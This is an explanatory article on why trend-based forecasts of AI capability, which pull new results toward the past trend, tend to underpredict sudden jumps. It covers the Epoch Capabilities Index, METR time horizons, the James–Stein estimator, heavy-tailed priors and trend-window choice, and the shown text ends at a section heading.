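# Shrinkage toward trend and the underprediction of sudden AI capability jumps

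## Trend forecasts, shrinkage and capability jumps

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) estimate what future systems will be able to do, and when. Developers and governments use them to judge how soon they need stronger safeguards. Most forecasters start from a pattern that has been stable. They extend the trend in past test results, use a base rate (how often similar events have happened in the past), or apply a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's loss (its average error on the data it learns to predict) or its score to its size, data or computing power.

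These methods tend to do well when progress is steady. It is less clear whether they systematically miss sudden gains, which matters most for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as cyberattack, help with biological weapons or automated AI research. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the science for policymakers, specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily. Its example is that models improved sharply at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. Researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of work on the inner mechanisms of models, similarly reports that scaling laws make a model's aggregate loss predictable before training, but that this kind of extrapolation fails for individual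 capabilities because of abrupt transitions during training.

### Measuring progress

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Interpreting ECI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. By then the best models score close to the maximum, so the test no longer distinguishes strong models from stronger ones. Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to address this. The index combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single number, so that models from different periods can be compared on one scale.

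The calculation rests on one equation, which Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, writes out as follows:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores together. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

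The other common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long skilled people take. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, explains the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to attempt the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve for the chance of success against the human time. The 50% horizon is where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, and the model usually finishes several times faster than a person would. Models can fail tasks shorter than their horizon and complete longer ones. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly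 a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so horizons in other fields, such as biology, could be very different.

Time horizons have grown exponentially, so their pace can be stated as a doubling time. If the horizon is h₀ today and doubles every d months, then after t months it is h₀ × 2^(t/d). Kwa and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure, found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it was about 3.6 months by November 2026. In one year, a one-hour horizon grows to a little over three hours at the older pace and to about ten at the newer one.

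### Trend lines, priors and shrinkage

Exponential growth is a straight line on a chart where each step up the vertical axis is a doubling. A trend line is a straight line fitted to past results on such a chart, and the simplest forecast extends it. The trend line also gives forecasters a prior, which is their belief about a quantity before they see the newest data.

Suppose a new model then scores far above what the prior implied. Part of the surprise may be luck. The model's training data may also have included the benchmark's questions, a problem that most developers do not track or disclose, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A sensible forecaster therefore settles on a figure between the score and the prior, usually a weighted average. This adjustment is called shrinkage, which means pulling an estimate away from the newest or most extreme evidence toward a prior,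 a group average or a long-run trend.

Shrinkage is common in practice, though often not by that name. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* advises policymakers to watch the slope of the time-horizon curve more than its latest point, because single estimates are noisy. Forecasters also tend to stay near the long-run trend when they choose between trends. The median forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* was a horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026, only a little above what the long-run trend implied. Both are reasonable responses to noise, but they lead to underprediction when the newest point is far above the line because the model really is that much better.

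### Measuring a jump in months

A jump can be measured in months of trend progress. In a hypothetical example, an index stands at 100 and has risen one point a month for years, so the trend implies 101 next month. Instead, a new model scores 108, seven points above trend. The trend would have taken seven more months to reach 108, so the jump equals seven months of progress.

A capability jump is a gain between successive models that is far above what the current trend implies. Its size is the distance above trend divided by the trend's monthly pace. How far above trend a gain must be to count as a jump depends on the usual scatter around the trend line. If monthly gains on the index often varied between zero and two points, a two-point gain in one month would not count.

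For time horizons, the same calculation uses doublings. A model whose horizon is four times what the trend implies is two doublings ahead. That is a jump of 14 months if the trend's doubling time is seven months, but only about seven months if the doubling time is 3.6 months. Because the same test result is a smaller jump against a faster trend, anyone who quotes the size of a jump should say which trend it was measured against.

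Lewis's deeper objection is that AI capability has no true measuring scale. The spacing of ECI points comes from the S-shaped curve in the equation, and other curves can fit the scores equally well. Time horizons have a similar problem. Lewis points out that if hours were a faithful measure of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 would exceed all earlier progress combined. Measuring jumps in months partly answers this objection, because the measurement then depends on when the trend would have reached the new score. Stretching or squeezing the vertical axis does not change that date, as long as the trend curve is rescaled with it. But forecasters still have to choose the axis on which the trend continues as a straight line, and that choice affects the answer beyond the existing data.

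A jump that takes a model past a test's hardest tasks is also hard to measure, even if the trend line is good. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

### Under-extrapolation, change of slope and capability jump

A forecast can be too low in three different ways. The table compares them using the invented index, which starts at 100 in month 0. The cautious forecaster expects progress to continue at half its past pace.

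| Month | Cautious forecast | Trend forecast, and index if the trend holds | Index if the pace doubles | Index if it jumps in month 1, then resumes the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.5 | 101 | 102 | 108 |
| 7 | 103.5 | 107 | 114 | 114 |
| 12 | 106 | 112 | 124 | 119 |

Under-extrapolation happens when a trend holds but the forecaster predicted less than it implied. The cautious forecaster expects the index to reach 106 after a year, but it stays on trend and reaches 112. Forecasters who keep a record of their old predictions can detect this error because the predictions are all too low. The way to correct it is to give more weight to the trend and less to the expectation of a slowdown.

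In a change of slope, the rate of progress rises or falls and stays at its new level. The trend forecaster misses here too, by one point in the first month and by 12 after a year, and giving the old trend more weight would not help. The forecaster has to notice the change and fit a new line to recent results. This takes several data points, and the forecaster may mistake ordinary scatter for a change in slope.

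A capability jump produces the whole forecast error at once. The trend forecast is seven points too low in month 1 and still seven too low in month 12, because the old pace has resumed from a higher level. Refitting the trend to earlier data would not have revealed the jump, and careless refitting afterwards makes the forecast worse. A forecaster who treats the eight-point gain in month 1 as the new monthly pace will predict 116 for month 2, when the index reaches only 109. It helps to assign an explicit probability to large gains in advance, test often, and have safeguards ready before the trend suggests they are needed.

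These are harder to tell apart in real time than the table suggests. In month 7, the doubled pace and the jump both put the index at 114, so someone who saw only that reading could not tell which had occurred. By month 12, the two differ by five points.

Real data can show a sudden jump and a steeper trend together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results on four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted later results. On three measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, two separate lines described the data best, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering) and one for other models. The reasoning models showed a one-off jump and a trend roughly two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well on any single measure, so the exact mix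 of jump and steeper slope is uncertain. The fourth measure, a coding test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Lewis adds that the ECI and the time horizon may share a measurement artefact, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

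### Thresholds and the tail

Developers have tied many of their safety commitments to measured capability. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer has said stronger safeguards are required. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve company policies and found such thresholds in nine, most often for biological weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research. The developer tests a model and strengthens safeguards if the results show that it has reached a threshold. In OpenAI's framework, a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, while one at the "Critical" level needs them during development as well.

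Elicitation is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. If elicitation is weak, the model scores below what it can do. The safety margin is how far below the threshold the developer starts to act.

Suppose the invented index has a threshold at 105. At the trend rate of one point a month, a model at 100 would take five months to reach it. Safeguards that take three months to build would be ready in time if the trend held, but not if the index jumped to 108 in the first month. Shrinkage can then hide that the model has crossed the threshold. A developer who gives equal weight to the new reading of 108 and the expected 101 will estimate the model at 104.5, just under the threshold, when it is actually three points over.

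Some thresholds instead concern the rate of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two routes to its AI-research threshold, one of which is a doubling of the rate of progress, plausibly because AI has taken over research or engineering work. The rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect and the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put progress at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads that assessment as a sign that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold, while Anthropic said in a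 filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" it. The range is consistent with both readings because it runs from well below two to well above it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily determine which reading is right.

When a threshold is set at a particular level, a useful forecast gives the chance of crossing it, and a forecast with a low average error can leave this out. Suppose that each month the index has a one-in-ten chance of gaining eight points and otherwise gains one. A forecaster who always predicts one point is exactly right in nine months out of ten and misses by 0.7 points on average, while one who always predicts eight misses by 6.3 on average. But for a developer at 100 with a threshold at 105, the more accurate prediction of one point leaves out the one-in-ten chance of crossing the threshold next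 month.

That chance lies in the tail, the rare, extreme outcomes at either end of a forecast distribution. Forecasters describe it with quantiles, the values that an outcome stays below with a given probability. In this example the median gain is one point, while the 95th percentile is eight. Forecasts can become more accurate near the median and less accurate in the tail. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) examined forecasts by language models for quantities whose growth accelerates and then shifts to a different pattern. More capable models did better when their forecasts were scored at a single conventional cutoff, but worse when the scoring of the same forecasts included the upper tail.

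A good forecast can still miss in a month with a jump. Conditional bias is the average error among cases selected by their true outcome. If we select only the months with jumps, the one-point forecast will be seven points too low every time, even if the forecaster stated the one-in-ten risk correctly. A fairer test is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives jumps a 10% chance each month, and sees them in about a tenth of months, has told the developer what it needs to know. A forecaster who gives them a 1% chance has left the developer unprepared, though the two forecasts will look equally good in most months.

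## How shrinkage gains average accuracy and loses it on outliers

A forecaster who sees a surprising test score has to decide how much of it to believe. In a simple case, statisticians can calculate the best answer exactly, and the same calculation shows how much accuracy that answer loses on extreme cases.

### The normal case

Let θ be the true capability of a new model. The forecaster's prior for θ is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance τ² and its centre at μ, the value the trend implies. A large τ means that models often stray far from the trend. A test then gives a result x, which equals θ plus random noise with variance σ². (Here σ is a standard deviation and has nothing to do with the S-shaped curve in the ECI equation.) The estimate with the lowest average squared error is

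estimate = Bμ + (1 − B)x, where B = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

B is the share of the variation in test results that comes from noise. If the test is exact, B is zero and the estimate equals the result. As the test gets noisier, B approaches one and the estimate stays close to the trend value. A forecast made before anyone has tested the model has no x to use, so B is effectively one and the forecast is the trend value.

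Now hold the true value fixed. The noise averages out to zero, so x equals θ on average, and the average error of the estimate is

Bμ + (1 − B)θ − θ = −B(θ − μ)

A model above the trend therefore gets an estimate that is too low on average, by a fraction B of its distance above the trend. The noise still scatters the estimate around that average, but shrinkage has scaled it down by 1 − B. Adding the two parts gives the average squared error for a given θ:

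(1 − B)²σ² + B²(θ − μ)²

The raw test result has an average squared error of σ². With shrinkage, the first term is smaller than σ², but the second term adds error that grows with the square of the distance from the trend.

With σ = τ = 1, B is 0.5. The mean squared error across all models falls from 1 to 0.5. The table shows how much that gain varies between models.

| True distance above trend | Average error of shrunk estimate | Average squared error, shrunk | Average squared error, raw |
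|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.73 | −0.87 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 3 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

The two methods are equally accurate for models at a distance of √(σ² + 2τ²) from the trend, which is about 1.73 here. If the prior is right, about 8% of models lie further out than that, half above the trend and half below. If one unit is worth three months of trend progress, shrinkage estimates that a model that is really nine months ahead is, on average, only four and a half months ahead.

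With a noisier test, shrinkage loses accuracy on fewer models, but its errors on those models are larger. With σ = 2 and τ = 1, only about 1.4% of models lie beyond the break-even point. But B rises to 0.8, so the estimate for a model three units above the trend is 2.4 units too low.

### The James–Stein theorem

The gain in this example depends on a correct prior, but shrinkage can also help without one. In *Estimation with Quadratic Loss* (1961), James and Stein proved that when someone estimates three or more quantities at once, a certain kind of shrinkage lowers the expected total squared error, whatever the true values are.

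Suppose there are k quantities, each with one observation Xᵢ whose noise has variance 1. The forecaster picks a guess μᵢ for each and adds up the squared distances between observations and guesses to get S. The James–Stein estimate of each quantity is

μᵢ + (1 − (k − 2)/S)(Xᵢ − μᵢ)

This is the earlier formula with (k − 2)/S in place of B. When the true values lie close to the guesses, S is mostly noise and the formula shrinks heavily. When they lie far away, S is large and the formula hardly shrinks. If the true values do come from a normal prior around the guesses, (k − 2)/S equals B on average, so the forecaster can learn the right amount of shrinkage from the observations. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes. *Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator* (Efron, 2023) describes it as a major topic whose early justification came from the James–Stein formula.

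The raw observations have an expected total squared error of k. The James–Stein estimates have an expected error of 2 when every guess is exactly right, and this rises towards k as the guesses get worse but always stays below it. With only one or two quantities, the theorem fails, and no method has a lower expected error than the raw observations for every set of true values.

The guarantee applies only to the total expected error. In an example with ten hospitals, *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models* (2012) reports that shrinkage cut this total from 10 to 4.5, but warns against reading the result as 0.45 for each hospital. Some hospitals can end up with a larger expected error as long as the others gain enough to offset it. Outliers also reduce the benefit to the rest of the group. *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022) points out that a few exceptional cases noticeably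 reduce the overall gain. In the formula, one distant observation inflates S, which weakens the shrinkage for every case.

### Roberto Clemente's batting average

In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) tried the method on baseball batting averages (hits divided by official at-bats). They used the averages of 18 major-league players after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict how each would bat over the rest of it. They deliberately included Roberto Clemente, an unusually good hitter, because they expected the method to work poorly for an extreme player.

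They transformed the players' averages so that all had about the same noise, then shrank each one towards the group average of .265. The formula gave the group average a weight of 0.791, so each player kept only about a fifth of his distance from it. Total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and the shrunk estimate was closer than the raw one for 15 of the 18 players.

Clemente was one of the other three. He had hit .400, and shrinkage put his estimate at .290, about a fifth of the way from .265 to .400. He hit .346 over the rest of the season, so the raw figure was .054 too high and the shrunk one was .056 too low. Shrinkage therefore did slightly worse than no adjustment. Clemente was much better than the group, but he had also been lucky in April.

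The calculation ignored Clemente's earlier seasons. They had already shown that he was exceptional, so the group average was the wrong centre for his prior. Similarly, the past trend may be the wrong centre for a forecaster's prior when there is good reason to think that a new AI model differs in kind from its predecessors.

### Capping the correction

The usual estimate under a normal prior has a large expected error when the truth is far from the prior's centre. In an earlier article, Efron and Morris proposed compromises between that estimate and the raw observation to address this. Their "limited translation" estimator stays as close as possible to the shrunk estimate without moving more than a fixed distance from the observation.

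In the baseball data, full shrinkage moved Clemente's estimate by 1.56 standard deviations. Capping the move at 0.68 gave an estimate of .351, very close to the true value. The table also includes the two players with the worst starts.

| Player | First 45 at-bats | Rest of season | Full shrinkage | Capped shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roberto Clemente | .400 | .346 | .290 | .351 |
| Thurman Munson | .178 | .316 | .244 | .218 |
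| Max Alvis | .156 | .200 | .239 | .194 |

The main benefit of the cap is that it limits the expected error for any single player. With full shrinkage, a player's expected squared error can reach 4.60, compared with about 1 for the raw average. With the cap, it cannot exceed 1.52, and the method keeps 80% of the expected reduction in error. The actual results were mixed, and one season is too little data to rank the methods by them. Total squared error with this cap was about 5.8, a little worse than with full shrinkage, while a looser cap did best at about 4.5.

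A cap on shrinkage can make an estimate worse. Munson's poor start was mostly bad luck, so full shrinkage correctly moved his estimate towards the group average, and capping that move raised the error from 1.08 standard deviations to 1.49.

*Estimation in moderately misspecified models* (2026) examines a capped estimator for a single quantity observed with noise of variance 1. The estimator never moves the observation by more than 0.502. Its expected squared error is 0.42 when the truth is exactly at the prior's centre, and at most 1.252 anywhere else. When the truth is far above the centre, the estimate is always 0.502 below the observation, so its expected squared error is the noise variance plus 0.502², or 1.252. The forecaster therefore accepts an error about a quarter larger than the raw observation's when the truth is far from the centre, in return for an error less than half as large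 when the truth is at the centre.

### Why heavy-tailed priors leave large signals alone

A forecaster can get much the same protection by choosing a heavy-tailed prior. A normal prior has thin tails, so it gives almost no probability to values far from the centre, while a heavy-tailed prior gives them a small but real probability. The choice matters a great deal for extreme results but hardly at all for ordinary ones.

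Bhadra and Polson (2026), in *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation*, work this out for surveys that estimate a rate, such as poverty or mortality, in many small districts. Their starting point is an identity known as Tweedie's formula. Let r be the distance of the observation above the prior's centre, and let m(r) be the probability density of observations at that distance, with noise included. Then

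correction = σ² × (slope of log m at r)

and the estimate is the observation plus the correction. Under a normal prior, m is a bell curve with variance σ² + τ², so log m is a parabola and its slope is −r/(σ² + τ²). The correction is −Br, as before, and it grows without limit as the observation moves out. Under the heavy-tailed prior that Bhadra and Polson study, m falls off roughly as 1/r² for large r. The slope of its logarithm is then −2/r, and the correction is about −2σ²/r, which shrinks towards zero.

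With σ = τ = 1, shrinkage lowers a result six units above the trend by three units under the normal prior and by about a third of a unit under the heavy-tailed one. It lowers a result twenty units above the trend by ten units under the normal prior and by a tenth of a unit under the heavy-tailed one.

A surprising result can come from unusual noise, an unusual model, or both. If noise and true ability both follow bell curves, extreme values of either are very rare, and the most plausible explanation attributes a fixed share of the surprise to noise and the rest to the model, however large the surprise is. If large true values are merely uncommon while large noise is still very rare, the most plausible explanation of a huge result is that the model really is that good.

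Bhadra and Polson's prior is the horseshoe. It gives each case its own scale, drawn from a distribution with a very long tail. The name comes from the U-shaped distribution of its shrinkage weights, with most cases expected to be either almost fully shrunk or almost untouched. Kulkarni, DasGupta and Vidakovic (2026), in *Horseshoe-Type Shrinkage from Ratio-Generated Priors*, prove for a broad class of heavy-tailed priors that when the signal is large, the estimate approaches the observation and its expected squared error approaches that of the raw observation. Priors whose tails fall off exponentially lie in between. Their correction levels off at a constant, so they behave much like a cap.

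A forecaster who worries about jumps can use a much simpler prior, in which 95% of models come from the usual normal distribution with τ = 1 and 5% come from a wider one with τ = 5 and the same centre. This mixture is not truly heavy-tailed, because it still pulls a very distant result about 4% of the way back to the centre, but it acts like a heavy-tailed prior over the range that matters. The table compares its estimates with those of the plain normal prior, and with a version of the normal estimate that can move a result by at most one unit.

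| Test result above trend | Normal prior | Normal prior, capped at one unit | Mixture prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 7.7 |

Heavy-tailed priors predict less accurately when the truth is smooth. Lip cancer rates in Scotland vary gradually across the map, and Bhadra and Polson found that a method that pools neighbouring districts predicted held-out districts best. The heavy-tailed horseshoe prior was more useful for flagging exceptional districts that smoothing had hidden. If AI progress were always gradual, a forecaster who smoothed heavily along the trend would also predict best.

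The argument also depends on the noise having thin tails. Bhadra and Polson's theorem limits the gap between the horseshoe estimate and the reported figure, so if a district's reported figure is badly wrong, the estimate will be almost as wrong. This contradicts their claim that corrupting one district's figure can move the estimate only by a bounded amount. A normal prior would at least remove a fixed share of the error. For AI, the obvious worry is leaked test questions. Before relying on a heavy-tailed prior, a forecaster should rule them out, or allow for them by giving the noise a heavy tail as well.

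### Conditional bias and missed jumps

If the prior is exactly right and a forecaster uses it for 10,000 models, with σ = τ = 1 and the trend at zero, about 170 models will have forecasts above 1.5. Those forecasts will average 1.75, and so will the models' true values. About 230 models will have true values above 2. Their true values will average 2.37, but their forecasts will average only 1.19.

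Both exercises use the same forecasts and differ only in how cases are chosen. The forecasts are right on average when cases are chosen by forecast, but too low on average when cases are chosen because they turned out high, which is the conditional bias of −B(θ − μ) again. For models exactly three units above the trend, noise would raise the forecast to the true value or higher only about once in 740 tries.

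Statisticians knew about this two-way relationship long before they had a theory of shrinkage. Francis Galton, who described regression to the mean in the nineteenth century, knew that the line for predicting children's heights from their parents' differs from the line for predicting parents' heights from their children's. Stigler (1990), in *The 1988 Neyman Memorial Lecture*, argues that the James–Stein result, which many people found paradoxical, is easy to understand from Galton's point of view.

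Choosing cases by their test scores does not create the same problem. A model often makes the news because it has the highest score of many. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) explains that the largest of many noisy estimates are likely to overstate the true values, and shrinkage corrects for that. In *Selective Inference*, García Rasines sets out the traditional Bayesian view that this kind of selection needs no further adjustment, because the estimate already takes the observed data as given. How well this protects against selection bias depends on how accurate the prior is.

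Critics of forecasts usually choose cases by outcome, listing the surprises and asking who predicted them. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that this practice is bound to discredit even the most skilful forecasts when the noise is large compared with the signal. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that if people check forecasts only after something extreme has happened, forecasters benefit from predicting extreme events all the time. It recommends grouping forecasts by what they predicted and comparing each group with its average outcome, which is simpler than choosing a scoring rule for rare events.

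It follows that a list of capability jumps that forecasters missed does not show that they did anything wrong.

### When a miss does reveal a fault

A real fault lies in the prior, and grouping forecasts by their predicted value can reveal it. The prior may have the wrong centre. Suppose the forecaster's trend value is one unit too low, with σ = τ = 1 as before. Every forecast then includes half of that error, so outcomes exceed forecasts by half a unit on average in every group, including those where nothing unusual was predicted. Under-extrapolation produces this pattern, and so does continuing to use an old trend after the slope has risen. The error is fairly easy to detect because it appears in ordinary cases.

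A prior whose tail is too thin is much harder to detect. Suppose that models come from the 95-to-5 mixture but the forecaster uses only the normal prior with τ = 1. The forecast is almost perfect for results two units above trend. For results six units above trend, the forecast is 3, while the true values average 5.7. The forecaster is making a real mistake about cases that anyone could have identified in advance from their test scores.

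But results that high occur in only about one in 170 models, so a forecaster who has followed a few dozen major releases may never have seen one. A good record on those releases can't show whether the forecaster's prior is correct or will fail badly at the next jump. Evidence about the tail has to come from other sources, such as the sizes of past jumps in a larger set of models or technologies.

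Forecasts made before a model exists are even harder to judge. Their central value will miss nearly all of any jump, so we can check only the probability the forecaster assigned to that jump.

### Low outliers and the cost of errors

Shrinkage errs on outliers below the trend as well as above it. A model three units below the trend gets an estimate that is 1.5 units too high. Alvis, the weakest hitter in the baseball data, got an estimate of .239 and went on to hit .200. Shrinkage therefore leads forecasters to underestimate models that leap ahead and overestimate models that disappoint, rather than making them pessimistic about AI in general.

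These errors have very different consequences near a capability threshold. In the earlier example, shrinkage hid a crossing by putting the model 3.5 points too low. A model at 94, as far below the trend value of 101 as that model was above it, would get an estimate of 97.5. That is 3.5 points too high, but the score and the estimate are both well below the threshold of 105, so the developer would do nothing differently.

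Average squared error does not reflect this difference, and it gives equal errors the same weight whichever quantity they concern. *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models* notes that users of the James–Stein method typically assume equal weights, even though errors about some hospitals may be more serious than errors about others. For a developer, underestimating a model's ability to help with biological weapons is far worse than underestimating its ability to do arithmetic.

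A forecaster can respond by shrinking less than the formula recommends, and a small reduction adds little to the average error. With σ = τ = 1, lowering the weight on the trend from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the average squared error from 0.50 to 0.52. For a model three units above the trend, it lowers the squared error from 2.5 to 1.8. In root-mean-square terms, which put errors back into the original units, the overall error rises by 2% while the error on the outlier falls by 15%.

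Engineers who forecast floods and droughts have found a similar tradeoff. Their standard tool is the Kalman filter, which updates an estimate as each new reading arrives and has the same conditional bias. *Conditional Bias-Penalized Kalman Filter for Improved Estimation and Prediction of Extremes* (Saifuddin, 2017) added a penalty for that bias and tested it in simulations. The penalty reduced error in the tails by 10 to 20% or more, and it raised overall error by at most 3% in the runs where conditions changed over time. An adaptive version in *Adaptive Conditional Bias-Penalized Kalman Filter for Improved Estimation of Extremes* (2022) reduced error at the extreme ends by 20 to 30% while performing about as well as the ordinary filter overall. Both sets of simulations were simple, with a single changing quantity, so they are weak evidence of how large the gain would be for AI forecasts.

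The drawback is that the forecasts are no longer calibrated. With a weight of 0.4 on the trend, when the forecast is three units above trend, the true value averages only 2.5 units above. Anyone who needs calibrated probabilities, for example to compare the cost of early safeguards with the risk of late ones, would do better to keep the correct forecast, including its tail, and apply the extra caution when deciding whether to act.

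## Choosing which past trend to extrapolate

A forecaster who centres a prior on the trend still has to decide how much past data to fit the trend to. In January 2026, extrapolating from seven years of METR's measurements gave a time horizon of about 16 hours for the best model by the end of the year, while extrapolating from the latest year alone gave about 54 hours.

The window is the stretch of past data that forecasters fit a trend to. A longer window averages out more noise but adapts more slowly when the pace of progress changes. Choosing a longer window is a form of shrinkage, because it pulls the estimate of the current pace towards the older pace.

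### Bias and variance in the length of the window

Suppose the invented index gained one point a month for years, and then its pace rose by δ points a month, m months ago. Each month's gain also varies randomly around the pace, with a standard deviation of s. The forecaster estimates the pace by averaging the gains of the last n months, where n is at least m. On average, the estimate is

(m/n) × new pace + (1 − m/n) × old pace

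The weight on the old pace, 1 − m/n, plays the same role as B did in the shrinkage formula. The average squared error of the estimated pace is

(1 − m/n)²δ² + s²/n

The first term is the squared bias, which grows as the window gets longer, and the second is the variance, which falls. The table assumes that the pace doubled six months ago, from one point to two, and that s = 2.

| Window | Average estimate after the doubling | Average squared error after the doubling | Average squared error if the pace never changed |
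|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 6 months | 2.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 9 months | 1.67 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 24 months | 1.25 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| 60 months | 1.10 | 0.88 | 0.07 |

The best window after the doubling is nine months, which includes three months from before it. The econometricians Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann established the general point in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (2007): it can pay to keep some data from before a break, because the reduction in variance outweighs the added bias. In this example, the best window is

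n = m / (1 − s²/(2mδ²))

If the change happened a year ago, this gives a window of about 14 months. If it happened two months ago, the denominator is zero, and the forecaster does best to ignore the change and use all the data. So even someone who knew when the pace had doubled would do best with an estimate that is too low on average. In practice, nobody knows the date or size of the change for certain. One method Pesaran and Timmermann consider is to average the forecasts from windows of many lengths.

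Short windows are even riskier when the noise is in the test scores themselves and the forecaster fits a line through them, because halving the window multiplies the variance of the slope by about eight.

Michael Clements and David Hendry studied why economic models that fit past data well later forecast badly. In *Forecasting Non-stationary Economic Time Series* (1999), they traced much of the failure to shifts in the average toward which a model's forecasts return. If an index's average gain rises from one point a month to two, a model built on the old average will keep forecasting a return to one-point gains. Its forecasts will be too low month after month, and estimating the old average more precisely won't fix them.

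One remedy is to correct each forecast by the latest error, which here means predicting that next month's gain will equal this month's. That removes the bias but carries all of this month's noise into the forecast. With s = 2, the average squared error in predicting a single month's gain is 8, compared with 5 for staying with the old pace. The correction reduces this error only if the change in pace is larger than the usual monthly scatter. Averaging several recent errors adds less noise, but the forecast takes longer to adapt.

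### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

METR researcher Ajeya Cotra explained the arithmetic behind one such choice in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the leading model at the time, with a horizon of about five hours.

| Window | Doubling time | Implied horizon at the end of 2026 | Same, counted from the release of Opus 4.5 |
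|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours | 19 hours |
| From 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours | 53 hours |
| 2025 only | about 3.5 months | 54 hours | 68 hours |

Cotra calculated the middle column only afterwards, and also noticed that the calculation should have started on 24 November 2025, when Anthropic released the model. The last column adds the missing month or so of growth.

Cotra made the January forecast with mental arithmetic, rounding the seven-month doubling time to two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours. Cotra then raised this to a median of 24 because the recent pace might be faster. Measured in doublings, 24 hours is about a quarter of the way from 20 to the two-year trend's figure, so Cotra in effect gave the old pace about three-quarters of the weight.

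The range around the median was also too narrow. Cotra's 20th percentile was about 15 hours and the 80th was about 40, but the two-year trend implied 43. Cotra thus gave less than a one-in-five chance that horizons would keep growing as fast as they had over the previous two years. Cotra had taken the faster pace seriously but had hardly considered the one-year trend. In hindsight, Cotra thought that using only the previous year would have worked better than using the previous seven.

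In February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. On 5 March, Cotra wrote that she no longer found it very plausible that AI agents would still be failing half of all 24-hour tasks by December. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours on the kinds of software task in METR's suite, if anyone could still measure it.

A horizon of 12 hours in early February that doubles every three and a half months reaches about 100 hours at the end of December. The revision therefore matches the trend from the shortest of the three windows, extrapolated from the newest reading with no shrinkage. The seven-year trend would have put the best model at about six and a half hours in February. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the reading alone did not rule out the seven-year trend. But Cotra had other evidence,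 including agents that had written a browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months.

Cotra also gave a reason to expect growth faster than any of the trend lines. A one-hour debugging task is hard to split among several people, but a month of software work usually divides into parts that different people can do. An agent that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much larger projects by dividing them up. Cotra's colleague Tom Cunningham proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need. If that is the better measure, the length of the tasks agents can do, counted in hours of one person's work, could start to grow faster than exponentially once tasks last for weeks. Cotra expected dividing projects up to work only in part, because people benefit from understanding the whole project.

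### Comparing both forecasts with METR's November figures

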